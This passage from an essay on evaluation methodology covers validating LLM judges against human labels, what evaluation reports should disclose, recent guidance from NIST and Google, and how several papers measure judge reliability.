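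A standing set becomes less useful as people adjust the judge's prompt to do well on it, because it no longer measures how well the judge does on other cases. Like any set of anchors, it also can't show how the judge handles a new system's mistakes. Evaluators can limit both problems by replacing part of the set with newly labelled random cases after each round, but then they have to keep labelling cases.

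### What a report should disclose

An evaluation report needs more than a high agreement figure, as Arawjo shows with 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters gave the topics nearly identical averages, from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale. A panel of six AI judges agreed with them well, with a kappa of 0.66 on a labelled sample, but it scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low. A standard test on the panel's scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random draws of the labels, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as human labels alone. Using the judges was therefore much cheaper than having people grade all 860 essays, but it gave no more protection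 against false findings than the human labels alone.

A useful report would therefore give the counts behind the agreement figure, separately for each condition. For the running example, with the labels split 74 and 126, they might be:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled at random | 74 | 126 |
| Right answers passed | 42 of 44 | 68 of 76 |
| Wrong answers passed | 3 of 30 | 25 of 50 |
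| Raw pass rate on all cases | 61% | 74% |
| Corrected accuracy | 60% ± 5.8 | 60% ± 7.7 |

These counts let a reader calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa, or try another correction. When an evaluation compares systems, each system needs its own counts. The report should also state:

- whether the headline score is raw or corrected, and by which method;
- the judge's exact version, provider, prompt and settings;
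- how the evaluator drew the labelled cases, who labelled them and how well the labellers agreed;
- whether anyone tuned the judge on those cases;
- which sources of uncertainty the intervals include;
- every condition on the original list, including those where the evaluator withheld a result.

Rao and Callison-Burch show why extra coefficients are a poor substitute for the counts. On pass-or-fail data, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient are all equal, so reporting several of them adds no evidence. Kappa is different, but like the others it stays the same if the human and judge verdicts are swapped, so none of them can show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

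Evaluators should also state how they treat missing verdicts. Suppose a judge declines to grade 20 of 100 answers and grades 72 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 90% if the evaluator excludes the 20 ungraded answers. If the evaluator counts the missing verdicts as fails, and 8 of those 20 answers are wrong, its accuracy is 80%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and readers need the 20% abstention rate to understand either.

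### What the guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft standard, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, and compliance is voluntary. The NAAIMES guide builds on the draft and recommends that evaluators check judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, keep logs of the judge's work and consider prediction-powered inference. It also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that the evaluator documents and approves the planned experiments before testing begins. But the guide doesn't specify how many human labels to collect or what to do if the judge fails the check.

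Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends giving the judge the same output several times to see whether its scores are stable, comparing it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and using several judges, either one for each criterion or at least two on the same output.

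The comparison with experts is the most valuable of these, because a judge can be stable and still badly biased. Google also suggests that agreement between several judges can help reveal deteriorating quality without immediate human review. This advice is weaker, because judges that share a bias will keep agreeing as it grows. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, which reduces double counting but doesn't remove the errors they share. As Lagonsin describes it, Google's audit also measures the judge without correcting its scores.

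### What papers report

Many papers fall short of even this guidance. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the 24 papers on AI judges they examined handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs in different ways, and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which studies whether raters can tell when a model's answer is wrong, did more than most to validate its judges. It compared three models with 19 undergraduates on 40 maths questions, ten from each of four case types. Choosing the questions by type was good practice, but ten per type is below Arawjo's minimum of 15. If the differences varied as much as in the running example, ten labels would reliably detect only shifts of about 43 points or more. Several students rated each question, which improves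 the reference labels but doesn't add questions.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a power analysis, which is rare. The paper compares AI-written names for concepts inside a model with names written by people, a slightly different task from grading. The analysis found that about 20 fully rated concepts would give more than 99% power to detect the observed difference. This calculation assumes that the true difference equals the observed one, so the result is weaker than it sounds. An evaluator planning a study should instead base the calculation on the smallest difference that would matter. The paper is careful to say that its result supports the overall comparison but does not certify each concept.

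Soumik's comparison of debiasing strategies reports its best judge's agreement rate (71.0%) and kappa (0.549), along with the sizes of its test sets. It also reports several biases separately. But to correct another evaluation's scores, the reader would still need labels from that evaluation.

Fronset comes closest to routinely withholding claims. It keeps a table of 468 measured offsets for 26 judges, and ranks a model on a task only if the 95% interval for the model's average score is within 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. About 74% of its combinations of model and task fail that test. The rule prevents many rankings based on noise, but a narrow interval can still be in the wrong place if the offsets are out of date.
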